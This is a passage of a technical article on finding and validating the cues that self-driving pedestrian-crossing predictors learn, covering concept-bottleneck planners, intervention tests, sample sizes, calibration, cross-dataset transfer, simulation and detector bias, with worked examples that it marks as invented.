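2. CW-Net, which sits in the middle of the planner, converts this summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner uses those concepts to choose a path.
4. A display shows the concepts while the car drives.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions. In Tomov (2026), *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, one of the paper's senior authors says CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

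They then installed it in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver. MIT News describes tests on a private track, while Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas. The car ran an earlier, experimental version of Motional's planner that had known gaps.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. This simple intervention test ruled out the driver's explanation. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. Setting the value of "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and checking whether the car drove on would test this new explanation just as directly.

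The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net's display indicated that it was not. According to Tomov, the car as a whole had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not using that detection. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had stopped the car. Learning this made the safety driver more careful around cyclists. In larger online studies with recordings from Las Vegas, the explanations also helped people without special training predict what the car would do.

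### How a list of concepts can hide a cue

CW-Net is good at exposing mistakes about the concepts on its list, but an unlisted cue could still influence the car by affecting the value of a listed concept.

Suppose the original planner brakes earlier for pedestrians who lean forward, and the list includes "approaching pedestrian" but nothing about posture. Two women stand equally far from the car, and only one leans forward. CW-Net is trained to copy the planner's braking, so training rewards it for giving "approaching pedestrian" a value of 0.9 for the woman who leans and 0.6 for the other. When the car brakes for the woman who leans, the display correctly shows that "approaching pedestrian" caused the braking, but not that her lean caused the higher value.

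Strict training on the concept labels could prevent this by giving both women the same value. The cue would then be lost, and the car would treat the women alike, unlike the original planner. An average difference of under 1% could easily hide such cases, because most driving doesn't involve a pedestrian who is about to step out. To search for unknown cues, researchers could run both planners on the same recordings and collect the scenes where only the original brakes, since something not on the concept list may have mattered in them.

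### Reasons in words

A language model can name any cue it has words for, so it doesn't need a fixed list of cues. OmniPredict, from Texas A&M University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, uses the language model GPT-4o to predict what pedestrians will do. SciTechDaily reports that, without training for the task, it was 67% accurate on JAAD and a second dataset, WiDEVIEW. A program that always gave the more common answer would score 72% on the full JAAD-beh set and 82% on the full JAAD-all set, so the 67% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people in the test crossed.

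Srikanth Saripalli, who led the project, claims that OmniPredict "understands why we do it". The reported evidence covers accuracy, speed and performance in different settings, but not whether a reason the model could give for a prediction actually produced it.

Several driving models also produce text about what they are doing. Gagvani and colleagues mention DriveLM and Alpamayo-R1, which answer questions about the scene, and Hint-AD, which aligns its descriptions with the driving network's internal representation. As with a probe, an aligned description may still reflect information that the network contains but does not use. Tomov warns that natural-language explanations can be easy to understand but inaccurate.

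Researchers could test a stated reason by editing the scene. Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance that a woman will cross and outputs the reason "she is looking at the car". If the prediction stays at 80% after an edit turns her head away, her gaze was probably not the reason, unless another cue took its place. If removing her forward lean lowers the prediction to 30% but the stated reason is still her gaze, the explanation leaves out a cause. Some models generate the reason before the prediction, so researchers can replace the reason and check whether the prediction changes.

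If a cue can't be put into words, even an honest explanation from the model can only give the closest description, such as "she seems about to step out".

### Cues that drivers name

To decide whether a candidate is new, researchers need to know which cues people already use. The PSI dataset is helpful here because it contains drivers' written explanations of whether they think a pedestrian intends to cross. PSI 1.0 has 110 videos and PSI 2.0 has 204. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, sorted the cues into four groups:

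| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attention | Gaze, head orientation, hesitation, commitment |
| Position | Distance to the kerb, crosswalk and car |
| Situation | Speed of the nearest vehicle, density of traffic |
| Interaction | Looking while stepping, hesitating while a vehicle slows |

The interaction group contains products of cues from the other groups, which can represent cues that depend on a combination. In the invented two-sign example, the product of the two signs has the same function as the network's extra unit. A model given this product can represent the cue by simple addition, but only if both signs are on the list.

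Ashayer and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.94 on PSI 1.0 and 0.79 on PSI 2.0. The correct answers in PSI are people's judgements of pedestrians' intentions, and the attention cues come from text that people wrote about the same videos. A high score therefore partly shows that people's explanations agree with their judgements, and it is not good evidence that the listed cues predict what pedestrians do.

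PSI's list is more useful for ruling out candidate cues than for confirming that they are unknown. A candidate that turns out to be head orientation can be ruled out because that cue is already familiar. But people may use a cue that is missing from the list without mentioning it, just as many people recognise a friend's walk without being able to describe it.

### A worked search

We know of no published search of this kind on a crossing predictor, so we invented the results here to show how the methods could work together.

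The researchers record 2,000 people standing at a kerb within 10 metres of a car, 600 of whom cross. They would need new recordings because few of the test pedestrians in the study by Azarmi and colleagues were that close. For people who cross, each clip ends 0.2 seconds before the heel rises, when the body has typically moved forward about 2.5 centimetres, or 4 pixels at 10 metres with the camera described earlier. For the others, the clip ends at a random moment.

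The predictor receives only the pose, rescaled to a constant height so that a growing figure can't reveal the car's speed. Twenty observers watch the full videos. Neither the predictor nor the observers were trained on any of these clips.

**Collecting the cases.** Most observers expect 1,380 of the people not to cross, but 180 of them do. The predictor flags 100 of those 180 (56%) and 60 of the 1,200 who stay put (5%). At the 5% rate, it would have flagged about 9 of the 180, so it must be using something that the observers missed or gave too little weight.

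The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the predictor's activations and group its features by activity, using the method of Gagvani and colleagues. They drop features that are almost always or almost never active, link pairs whose activity has a correlation above 0.35, and keep linked groups of at least three features. One group is strongly active for 40 of the 100 cases and for only 15 of the 1,200 people who stayed put. In most of the 40 clips, the person leans slightly forward, bends one knee and looks along the pavement instead of at the traffic.

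**Edit the pose.** The researchers change these signs one at a time, give the edited poses to the predictor and average its output:

| Edit to the 40 poses | Mean predicted probability of crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Move the elbows by a similar distance | 0.70 |
| Straighten the knee | 0.69 |
| Remove the forward lean | 0.38 |
| Turn the head towards the traffic | 0.42 |
| Remove the lean and turn the head | 0.40 |

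The knee has little effect on the prediction. Removing the lean lowers the probability by 0.33, and turning the head lowers it by 0.29. With both edits, the probability stays at about 0.4, rather than falling to 0.09 as it would if the two effects added up. This suggests that the predictor responds to the combination of leaning forward and looking along the pavement. As a check, the researchers add the lean to people who are standing upright. The prediction should rise for those looking along the pavement, but not for those looking at the traffic.

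Head orientation appears in the PSI groups, but forward lean and the combination of the two do not, so the candidate may be a teachable cue.

**Write down the hypothesis.** Before making any new recordings, the researchers commit to two predictions:

- *About pedestrians:* among adults at a kerb within 10 metres whose trunks have moved at least 2 centimetres forward in the last half second, those who look along the pavement step into the road within one second more often than those who look at the traffic.
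- *About the predictor:* for the people who look along the pavement, removing the lean lowers the predicted probability by at least 0.2 on average, while moving the elbows by the same distance changes it by less than 0.05.

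## How can a cue be shown to be real?

The two written predictions at the end of the invented search can come apart. People who lean forward while looking along the pavement may step out unusually often even if the predictor takes no account of the posture, and the predictor may respond to the posture even if it means nothing on another street. Neither prediction explains why the posture and the step go together. When someone calls a cue "real", they may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different test:

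| Claim | Test that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model uses the cue | Change the cue in the model's input, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the prediction changes |
| The cue predicts stepping out in new places | Record people in places that played no part in the search, and count how many step out with and without the cue |
| The cue belongs to the process that produces the step | Alter that process, for example by making people hurry, and check whether the cue changes with it |

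A predictor can rely on the texture of one camera's images even though that texture predicts nothing in another car. The widening bounding box, a hypothetical side effect of the software that draws the boxes, would predict steps into the road on any street where cars run that software, but it has no part in how a person starts to walk.

### Fifty false finds in a thousand

Suppose researchers test 1,000 combinations of lean, foot angle and head turn that are unrelated to crossing. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look predictive by chance. If they also test 10 useful combinations and detect 8, about 50 of the 58 combinations that look predictive are still useless.

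The standard remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 here. This requires knowing how many combinations were tried. Training a network also searches a huge number of combinations, but it doesn't produce a count of them. So researchers who extract a candidate cue from a trained network can't correct for all the alternatives, and they have to test the cue on people who played no part in the training or the search.

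Rare cues are much harder to verify. If one pedestrian in 500 shows a cue, we would expect about four of PIE's 1,842 pedestrians to show it. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) divides the pedestrians into 880 for training, 243 for validation and 719 for testing, so we would expect one or two with the cue in the test set. There is a 24% chance that the test set has none.

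Suppose all four carriers in PIE step out. Since 28% of PIE's pedestrians cross, the probability that four picked at random would all cross is $0.28^4 \approx 0.006$. Among 1,000 useless combinations with four carriers each, about six would match this result by chance. Four carriers are too few to produce a result below the corrected threshold, even if all of them cross.

The table gives rough sample sizes for a cue with this frequency. The first two rows are for a cue that doubles the chance of crossing from 28% to 56%, with a 20% risk of missing the effect.

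| Aim | Carriers needed | Pedestrians to record |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm one combination, chosen in advance | 22 | 11,000 |
| Find it among 1,000 candidates | 64 | 32,000 |
| Measure how many carriers cross, to within 10 percentage points | 96 | 48,000 |

At the rate PIE recorded pedestrians, recording 11,000 would take about 36 hours and recording 48,000 would take over 150. A company with a fleet of cars could do that easily, but it would be a lot of work for a university group with one car, mostly because somebody has to label the recordings.

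Choosing the combination in advance reduces the recording needed by about two thirds, but only if the researchers also fix its exact definition in advance. "Leans forward" could mean 1, 2 or 3 centimetres, over a quarter, a half or a whole second. With three possible cut-offs for the head angle and two definitions of stepping out, the hypothesis has 54 versions. Researchers who choose among them after seeing the data are searching again. The researchers in the invented search therefore wrote down exact distances and times before making new recordings.

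These numbers also hold only if each pedestrian is an independent case. Four friends who cross together are closer to one case than to four. Several clips of one person are certainly not independent, and crossing datasets contain many such clips. *TrajFusionNet+* uses 4,770 training clips from PIE, an average of more than five per pedestrian if its training set is the usual 880 pedestrians. A significance test that treats each clip as an independent case will make a cue look much better established than it is.

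### Testing in another place

Models are usually tested on new pedestrians from the same recordings they were trained on, so the streets, camera and annotators are the same. A harder test is to train a model on one dataset and evaluate it on another. Gesnouin and colleagues did this for crossing predictors in 2022. According to *TrajFusionNet+*, they found that many models had overfitted substantially, learning patterns in their own dataset that didn't carry over to others, despite good scores in the usual test.

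*TrajFusionNet+* introduces a related test, in which one model trains on PIE and JAAD-all together and is then scored on each. JAAD has no numerical speeds, so the models in this test do without speed. The paper also reports what happens when its own model loses speed but still trains on one dataset at a time, which lets us separate the two changes:

| Training of TrajFusionNet+ | AUC on PIE | AUC on JAAD-all |
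|---|---|---|
| One dataset at a time, with speed | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| One dataset at a time, without speed | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Both datasets together, without speed | 0.84 | 0.78 |

On PIE, removing speed accounts for most of the drop in score, as we would expect if the model had been benefiting from the human driver's judgement. On JAAD-all, removing speed does not lower the score, but joint training lowers it by 0.08. The paper suggests that overfitting may be the cause, because a model trained on one dataset can exploit its peculiarities and joint training makes that harder. Alternatively, the training settings may suit the combined data less well.

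Joint training is still a weaker test than the one Gesnouin and colleagues used, because the model was trained on both datasets. A network that recognises which camera took the picture could learn one set of shortcuts for Toronto and another for JAAD, and it would then score well on both but fail on data from a third location.

Several models did badly even so. On JAAD-all, four of the six jointly trained models were less accurate than always predicting "no crossing", which would be right about 82% of the time. The worst, a recurrent network by Yang and colleagues, was right 20% of the time, with an AUC of 0.50, because it predicted a crossing for almost everyone. TrajFusionNet+ did best on PIE, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.80 for its predecessor. However, all five of the predecessor's PIE scores are identical to PCPA's and don't fit the predecessor's accuracy on the combined data, so they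 may be a copying error.

Unlike the network that failed outright, PCPA ranked pedestrians fairly well on JAAD-all, with an AUC of 0.76, even though its accuracy was only 70%. Its threshold for predicting a crossing was too low. From its precision (0.35) and recall (0.85), we can work out that it predicted a crossing for over 40% of pedestrians, more than twice as many as crossed.

### Calibration error

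Calibration error measures how far the probabilities themselves are off. Researchers sort the predictions into $B$ bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of people in it who crossed. The expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\,\right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pedestrians in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average predicted probability and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share who crossed. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pedestrians in a new city, with three bins:

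| Average prediction | Pedestrians | Share who crossed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 250 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The error is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.125$. If everyone in a bin is treated as tied, the AUC is 0.81, which most people would call a decent transfer result. But a car that relies on a score of 0.9 will be wrong about four in ten of the people given that score.

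A model that gives every pedestrian the local average has a calibration error of zero but doesn't help the car distinguish between individuals, so a low error isn't enough to show that a cue is real. The overall error is also nearly useless for judging a rare cue. If one pedestrian in 500 shows the cue, those pedestrians add at most 0.002 to the total, even if the model is completely wrong about all of them. Researchers need to calculate the gap between predicted and observed rates of stepping into the road among those pedestrians alone, which again requires finding enough of them.

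A model's overall score in a new city is only indirect evidence about any particular cue. The score can fall because the model also relied on box sizes or camera texture, even if the lean still predicts crossing just as well. If few people lean, the score can also hold steady when the lean no longer predicts crossing. To test the cue directly, without the model, researchers apply its fixed definition in the new city and compare how often people cross with and without it. They compare people within each place because the overall share who cross varies so much between places.

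The evidence that a cue works in new places depends on how many places were studied, as well as how many people. Data on ten thousand pedestrians in Toronto would establish very precisely what a lean means there, but not whether it means the same thing in other cities.

### Editing a recording

In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the scene, hold the rest fixed and observe whether the prediction or the outcome changes. The easiest way to do this is to edit a recording. Gagvani and colleagues edited images for their planner, first using an object detector to list what each scene contained so that the edits would make sense. For example, the software added pedestrians only where a crosswalk was visible.

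The edit may still change more than the researchers wanted. *SparseWAM* (2026) describes edits that remove the vehicle ahead, insert a pedestrian, or change the scene to night or rain, with 400 pairs of each kind. Such edits can fail without warning when part of the vehicle stays in the picture, or when the editing model alters the road layout or another road user. Human reviewers rejected 1.82% of the first attempts. That low rate may not hold for subtler cues, because a reviewer can easily see whether a vehicle has gone but can't see whether a three-pixel lean has gone, or whether the texture of the person's coat changed at the same time.

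Redrawing the person in her original pose gives a baseline for this. Let $x_i^{\text{same}}$ be the clip of pedestrian $i$ after that dummy edit, and $x_i^{\text{cue}}$ the clip after the editing model has redrawn her without the lean. The effect of the lean on the prediction $f$ is then

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{\text{same}}) - f(x_i^{\text{cue}})\right].$$

If the average prediction is 0.71 for the untouched clips, 0.66 after the dummy edit and 0.38 after removing the lean, then redrawing accounts for 0.05 of the 0.33 drop and the lean for 0.28. This split is valid only if both edits disturb the picture in roughly the same way.

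Crossing predictors need video, which is harder to edit than a single image. In *TrafficImag*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an edit of roadside-camera footage as successful only if it meets four conditions: the starting scene is correct, the altered road user follows a possible route and behaves as requested, the interactions with others are consistent, and everything else stays the same. They found that generating the video was the main obstacle. For now, a predictor that takes joint positions as input is much easier to test than one that takes images, because researchers can move the joints directly.

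Even perfect editing can't show what the pedestrian would have done. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a similar problem for the car: how to work out from a full recording what the front camera would have shown if the car had braked earlier. The answer has to be about that episode and those people, because a merely plausible continuation is no use to an accident investigator. If researchers edit out a woman's lean and have a model generate the next two seconds, the video will show her doing what the model has learned that people who aren't leaning tend to do, so it is evidence about the model. Edited recordings therefore support the claim that a predictor uses a cue, but they aren't evidence for or against the two claims about pedestrians.

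### Deleting road users who don't matter

If people agree that something in a scene is irrelevant, deleting it should not change a good forecast. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this on recordings from Waymo. Its models forecast where the recording car would go, so the study does not cover pedestrians' decisions or posture. It is still the most thorough test of this kind among the studies discussed here.

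Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every other car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the car, including any they were unsure about. A single vote made a road user count as relevant, yet on average only 13% of road users did. The researchers then deleted the rest. This was easy because the recordings store each road user as a track with a flag that marks it as valid, and switching off the flag removes the road user without leaving a smudge in an image.

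Each model proposes six paths. The error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six,

$$\mathrm{minADE} = \min_{k \le 6}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\hat{s}^{\,k}_t - s_t\right\|,$$

where $s_t$ is the car's true position at time $t$ and $\hat{s}^{\,k}_t$ is its position on path $k$. For a model called MultiPath++, deleting all the irrelevant road users raised the average error from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, which is only 5%. But the forecast got better in 43% of scenes and worse in most of the others, so the changes largely cancelled out. When Roelofs and colleagues ignored the sign and averaged the size of the change in each scene, it came to 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. The other models they tested changed by 25% to 35%.

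These percentages are easy to misread as the share of a model's reasoning that rests on irrelevant things. The other deletions give a better idea of what is going on:

| Road users deleted | Average size of the change in error |
|---|---|
| All the relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| All the irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant ones as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |
| All the stationary ones | 0.089 m |

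When equal numbers of each were deleted, irrelevant road users changed the error about a third as much as relevant ones, so the models could evidently tell them apart to some extent. Much of the larger effect of deleting all the irrelevant ones seems to come from emptying the scene, since they made up 87% of the traffic and a nearly empty street may be unlike anything in training. Training one model with stationary road users randomly deleted reduced its sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, which fits that explanation.

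Roelofs and colleagues also suspect that the models used the other vehicles, instead of the map, to infer where the road runs. In some scenes, the models forecast paths that broke traffic rules once those vehicles were removed. A row of parked cars is real information about where the road runs, even though it doesn't cause the car being forecast to turn.

The method is of limited help in a search for unknown cues because it treats any reliance on things that people consider irrelevant as a fault, and a cue that people don't use is by definition one they would consider irrelevant. If five people agree that the angle of a woman's back foot doesn't matter, and altering the angle changes the prediction, we know that the model uses the angle. To find out whether the model or the five people are right, somebody has to count how often pedestrians with each foot angle step into the road in new recordings.

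### Actors on a test track

On a test track, researchers can vary a pedestrian's posture in front of real sensors. Xsens, which makes motion-capture equipment, reports that the French research institute VEDECOM has used it to record pedestrians on a track with a prototype automated vehicle. The body measurements can be synchronised with data from the vehicle's camera, lidar and GPS. We cite Xsens's customer story only as evidence that the set-up is practical.

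Researchers could test the invented cue by having actors stand at a kerb in all four combinations of posture (leaning or upright) and gaze (along the pavement or at the traffic). Motion capture would show whether the actors had changed anything else, which no one can check in an edited video. If the predicted chance of stepping rises only for the combination that makes up the cue, the model uses that cue. The actors' steps would not be evidence of how real pedestrians behave, because the researchers would have told the actors when to step.

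An actor who leans without meaning to walk may brace herself in a way that a real pedestrian doesn't, so it would be better to let the lean arise naturally. Volunteers could wait for a signal to walk that is sometimes withdrawn, as in Kwag and colleagues' traffic-light experiment. Some would start preparing to walk and then stay put.

The same set-up could test whether a cue belongs to the process that produces the step. People seem to prepare for less time when they hurry, so a cue that is part of the preparation should then start closer to the moment the heel rises. If it still appears as early, it probably comes from something else, such as the way people stand when they expect a signal. Force plates under the kerb would show directly whether the cue's timing changes with that of the shift in pressure. We don't know of anyone who has done this with a cue taken from a crossing predictor.

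### Simulated pedestrians who start without preparing

Simulators could help with the shortage of data, because they can produce 48,000 pedestrians overnight. However, what they can show about a cue depends on how those pedestrians behave before they step into the road.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most capable current models, which runs in the driving simulator CARLA. The simulated pedestrian receives noisy estimates of the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away. It learned to cross by trial and error, with a reward of 40 for reaching the other side, a penalty of 120 for being hit, and smaller penalties for taking time, running or coming close to a vehicle.

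The new pedestrian reproduces ten patterns that researchers have observed in people, although nobody programmed them directly. It hesitates more in dense traffic, accepts a gap after a long wait that it would have refused at first, and sets off earlier when a car stops 8 metres short of the crossing than when it stops 4 metres short. By the same paper's count, CARLA's built-in walker shows three of the ten. Vehicles hit the new pedestrian in 7.5% of episodes and the built-in one in 23.3%. This is a clear improvement, although both figures are far above real collision rates and the comparison with people mostly concerns the direction of each effect.

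All of these patterns concern when and how fast the pedestrian moves. Every 0.3 seconds the model chooses one of four commands, and each command sets a speed:

| Command | Speed |
|---|---|
| Stop | 0 m/s |
| Walk | 1.2 m/s |
| Run | 3.0 m/s |
| Back | −2.0 m/s |

After a new command, the model delays the change in speed by an average of 0.35 seconds to represent the time a person's body needs to respond. During that time, a real person's weight is shifting and their trunk is starting to lean, but Wang and colleagues model only the delay. They don't claim to model posture, and they list gaze among the omissions. A thesis proposal from Télécom Paris (2026) describes a similar gap in driving and traffic simulators generally, where most pedestrians are mainly moving trajectories, although gaze, head orientation and posture convey intent on real streets.

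A researcher who looked for the forward lean in this simulator would find that it predicts nothing, and might discard a cue that works on real streets. They could just as easily overrate a cue. Every episode starts with a pedestrian at one end of a crosswalk who is trying to reach the other, so nobody is waiting for a bus or talking to a friend, and standing at the kerb would look like an excellent sign of crossing. A network might also learn a quirk of the animation, such as a foot that twitches one frame before the figure moves off.

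Researchers could animate the simulated figures with motion-capture recordings of people starting to walk. This would help to show whether a predictor uses the lean, and how a car behaves when its predictor does. But they couldn't use the simulation to find out how often a lean leads to a step, because they would have set that frequency themselves.

Simulation is better suited to testing for the speed shortcut, because the test needs pedestrians who react to the car. Pedestrians in the new model react to the car's speed, distance and braking.

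### A cue that works for no known reason

Suppose a cue passes every predictive test. It held in 20 cities that weren't used to find it, with different cameras and in different seasons, and editing it changes the prediction as expected. If nobody can explain why people who show it step into the road, has it been validated?

The case for accepting a cue that no one has explained starts with the car's need for a correct probability. If the cue gives warning of steps that other cues miss, leaving it out until physiologists have explained it could lead to avoidable deaths. Requiring an explanation would also exclude few false cues, because people can invent a sensible one for almost any posture. The safety driver who blamed the traffic cone had a sensible explanation, and it was wrong. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without an agreed account of how they work, relying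 on trials and careful monitoring instead.

The case against accepting an unexplained cue is that predictive tests cover only the conditions tested. If 20 cities chosen at random all pass, then at the usual 95% confidence level up to 14% of all cities could still fail, and that figure applies only to cities as they were during the tests. When the mechanism is known, engineers can work out many of the exceptions beforehand. For example, they know without any data that the forward lean won't warn of somebody who walks straight into the road. With an unexplained cue, nobody knows which exceptions to look for, and the first sign of one may be an accident. Anaesthetics are also an imperfect comparison, because an anaesthetist watches the patient throughout and can usually correct the dose, while a car that has failed to brake may have no time left to do so.

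We think the cue has been validated as a predictor for the range of conditions tested, and that "validated" shouldn't be used without naming that range. Whether the cue is part of the process that leads a pedestrian to step out is still unknown. How much this matters depends on how similar the streets where the cars will drive are to those in the tests, and researchers can partly find that out without a full explanation of why the cue works. For example, if the cue still predicts stepping after a change of camera, detector and pose software, it is unlikely to be an artefact of any of them.

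Understanding the mechanism behind a cue can't replace the counting either. The mechanism behind the forward lean is well understood, but we know of no study that has measured how often a lean at a real kerb is followed by a step.

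## When does a learned cue stop working?

Suppose somebody does count how often people who lean forward at a kerb then step out. Let $a$ be the share of people who lean among those who step out, $b$ the share who lean among those who stay put, and $\pi$ the share of all pedestrians who step out. Then

$$P(\text{step} \mid \text{lean}) = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + b(1-\pi)}, \qquad P(\text{step} \mid \text{no lean}) = \frac{(1-a)\pi}{(1-a)\pi + (1-b)(1-\pi)}.$$

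Take invented values of $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.05$, with PIE's 28% for $\pi$. A well-calibrated model that sees nothing but the lean will learn to output 82% for people who lean and 14% for everyone else. It will keep producing those two numbers after the street has changed:

| What changes | True chance with the lean | True chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 14% |
| Half as many of those who step out lean first ($a = 0.3$) | 70% | 22% |
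| More people lean and stay put ($b = 0.2$) | 54% | 16% |
| Fewer people step out ($\pi = 0.1$) | 57% | 4% |
| More people step out ($\pi = 0.5$) | 92% | 30% |

The right-hand column shows the dangerous case. A car that relies on a lean to predict when a pedestrian will step into the road will underestimate the chance that someone steps out without leaning.

### People who start differently

A wheelchair user does not lift a heel or shift weight from one foot to the other before crossing. She may lean as she pushes the wheels, but by then she is already moving. If she never leans beforehand, her true chance of crossing in the example is 28%, but the model predicts 14%. The model learned in training that people who are about to cross usually lean, so it treats her upright trunk as evidence that she will stay.

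A weight shift does not mean the same thing in everyone. In Parkinson's disease, the main subject of the study by Cohen and colleagues, repeated weight shifts delay the first step, so a predictor trained on healthy walkers might expect the step too early. The older adults in Kwag and colleagues' traffic-light experiment called off a start less often than the young ones, so the start of a weight shift may be a slightly more reliable sign of a step in an older person.

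Someone wearing a heavy rucksack leans forward to keep the combined weight over her feet. A network that relies on the angle of the trunk would misread this constant lean as a sign that she is about to step, while one that relies on how far the trunk moved in the last half second would not. A cane takes some of the weight that would otherwise shift between the feet, so we expect a smaller movement before a step. These are inferences from how people start walking, not measured failures of a crossing predictor.

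Traffic rules and habits also differ. Every place in JAAD and PIE drives on the right, so a pedestrian on the near pavement stands on the right of the image and faces left. In Britain or Japan, she stands on the left and faces right. A network trained on JAAD or PIE has seen that view mostly in people on the far pavement, who had further to walk before they were in the car's way. Engineers can fix this by mirroring half of the training clips. On some streets, people routinely lean out past parked cars to check for traffic. This habit again raises $b$ and is harder to correct for. The poor transfer between datasets that Gesnouin and colleagues found is consistent with problems like these, but doesn't show which cues failed.

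### Pedestrians whom the detector misses

A cue is useless if the detector misses the pedestrian. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. They used the annotated joints to sort pedestrians by posture, then compared how often each detector missed each group. For example, they counted legs as "aligned" if neither knee was bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs were close to parallel.

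Detectors tended to miss people more often when their legs were aligned, their elbows were straight or they were seen from the side. This is a problem for using a pedestrian's lean as a cue, because a person standing at a kerb and facing the road is side-on to the car, usually with legs together. The elbow result is more encouraging for using loads as a cue, since people often bend their elbows to carry something or hold a phone.

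With this many pedestrians, almost any gap is statistically significant. If a detector misses 8% of people, we calculate that a difference of about 0.3 percentage points between side views and other views would pass the usual 5% test. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's $h$, which measures the size of a gap between two miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and doesn't grow with the sample:

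$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{m_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{m_2}\right|.$$

Detectors missed pedestrians much more often when their legs were hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, ALFNet missed 44% of all pedestrians. Its miss rate was 32 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible ($h = 0.65$), but only 6 points higher when the left ear was hidden. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 8% overall and had a gap of 9 points for the ankle. The ankle and ear gaps are not quite comparable, because turning the head away hides an ear but leaves the person's outline intact, while a hidden ankle often means that a parked car covers half the person.

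Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier studies by other researchers that found detection gaps by age, sex and skin tone. Detectors overlooked children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults and had a miss rate 1.19% higher for women than for men. In low light, precision was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin. The precision figure is hard to interpret because precision depends on false detections, which contain no person and so have no skin tone. One of the studies found stronger biases at night, but it used fewer than 5,000 hand-labelled pedestrians per dataset.

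All of these figures concern detection in still images. A tracker can bridge a single missed frame, though that helps less if the person stands still and the detector misses her for the same reason in every frame. A gap in detection is also weak evidence about prediction, because a model could detect every child and still fail to predict when children will run. We have no measured gap in crossing prediction by age, skin tone or disability to report.

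### A smoother pose and a retrained network

Replacing a part of the car can remove a cue even when nothing on the street changes. If the 60-degree camera from the earlier example is replaced with a 90-degree one that has the same number of pixels, the 41-millimetre lean shrinks from about 7 pixels to about 4 at 10 metres. Engineers would at least expect a new camera to need checks.

A software update can also stop a learned cue from working, even when the update looks like an improvement. Suppose a new pose estimator averages each joint's position over the last nine frames, or 0.3 seconds, to remove jitter. Its keypoints are steadier and probably match hand-labelled positions better for people who stand still or walk at a constant pace. But averaging also makes every movement appear later in the keypoints. About 0.38 seconds before the heel rises, the body has moved 1.2 centimetres, but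 the averaged keypoints show only about 0.6. A predictor that learned to respond to 1.2 centimetres will now respond later or not at all.

A network can stop using a cue after retraining, even if every input stays the same. Several cues often carry the same information, and the random starting weights partly determine which ones the network uses. Two networks with the same accuracy may therefore rely on different cues. If the old network used a pedestrian's lean and the new one mostly uses the position of the bounding box, their predictions will match for nearly everyone but differ for the few people whose lean was the only warning.

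### When people know that the car will yield

The people in JAAD and PIE were dealing with human drivers, who might not stop. Consider a woman who wants to cross in front of a car that would hit her if it kept its speed. She believes that it will yield with probability $q$. If a collision would cost her $C$ and waiting would cost her $W$, she gains by stepping out when

$$(1-q)\,C < W.$$

Suppose a pedestrian would accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of being hit to avoid waiting. She stays at the kerb if she thinks drivers yield 99% of the time, but steps into the road if experience has taught her that one company's cars always yield. Those cars are careful because they predict what pedestrians will do, and their predictions have therefore changed the behaviour they were trained to predict.

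The PIE dataset gives an idea of how large the effect could be. It includes 898 people who wanted to cross but did not. We don't know how many of them the traffic put off, but if a quarter of them stepped out in front of cars they trusted, the share of pedestrians who cross would rise from 28% to 40%. In the invented example, someone who doesn't lean would then have a 22% chance of stepping out, while the model would still output 14%.

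Some cues would also become less useful. People who trust the car may stop glancing at it before they cross, and people who no longer pause at the kerb won't show the lean that comes with starting from a standstill. The lean would still be a good sign that someone who had stopped was about to cross.

Retraining on new recordings would help only for a while, because the recordings reflect how the cars drove at the time. If the company later made its cars more assertive, people would learn to wait again. This is an argument from incentives, not a measured effect. JAAD and PIE can't be used to test it, and Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrians react to the car in front of them but don't learn a company's reputation over months. A good test would record the same street before and after automated cars became common there.

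### No test, no alarm, no owner

When engineers design a cue, such as head direction, someone is responsible for measuring it and can check each new version of the software against labelled examples. There is no such test for a learned cue that nobody has identified, and no team is responsible for keeping it, so a new version can lose the cue without anyone noticing.

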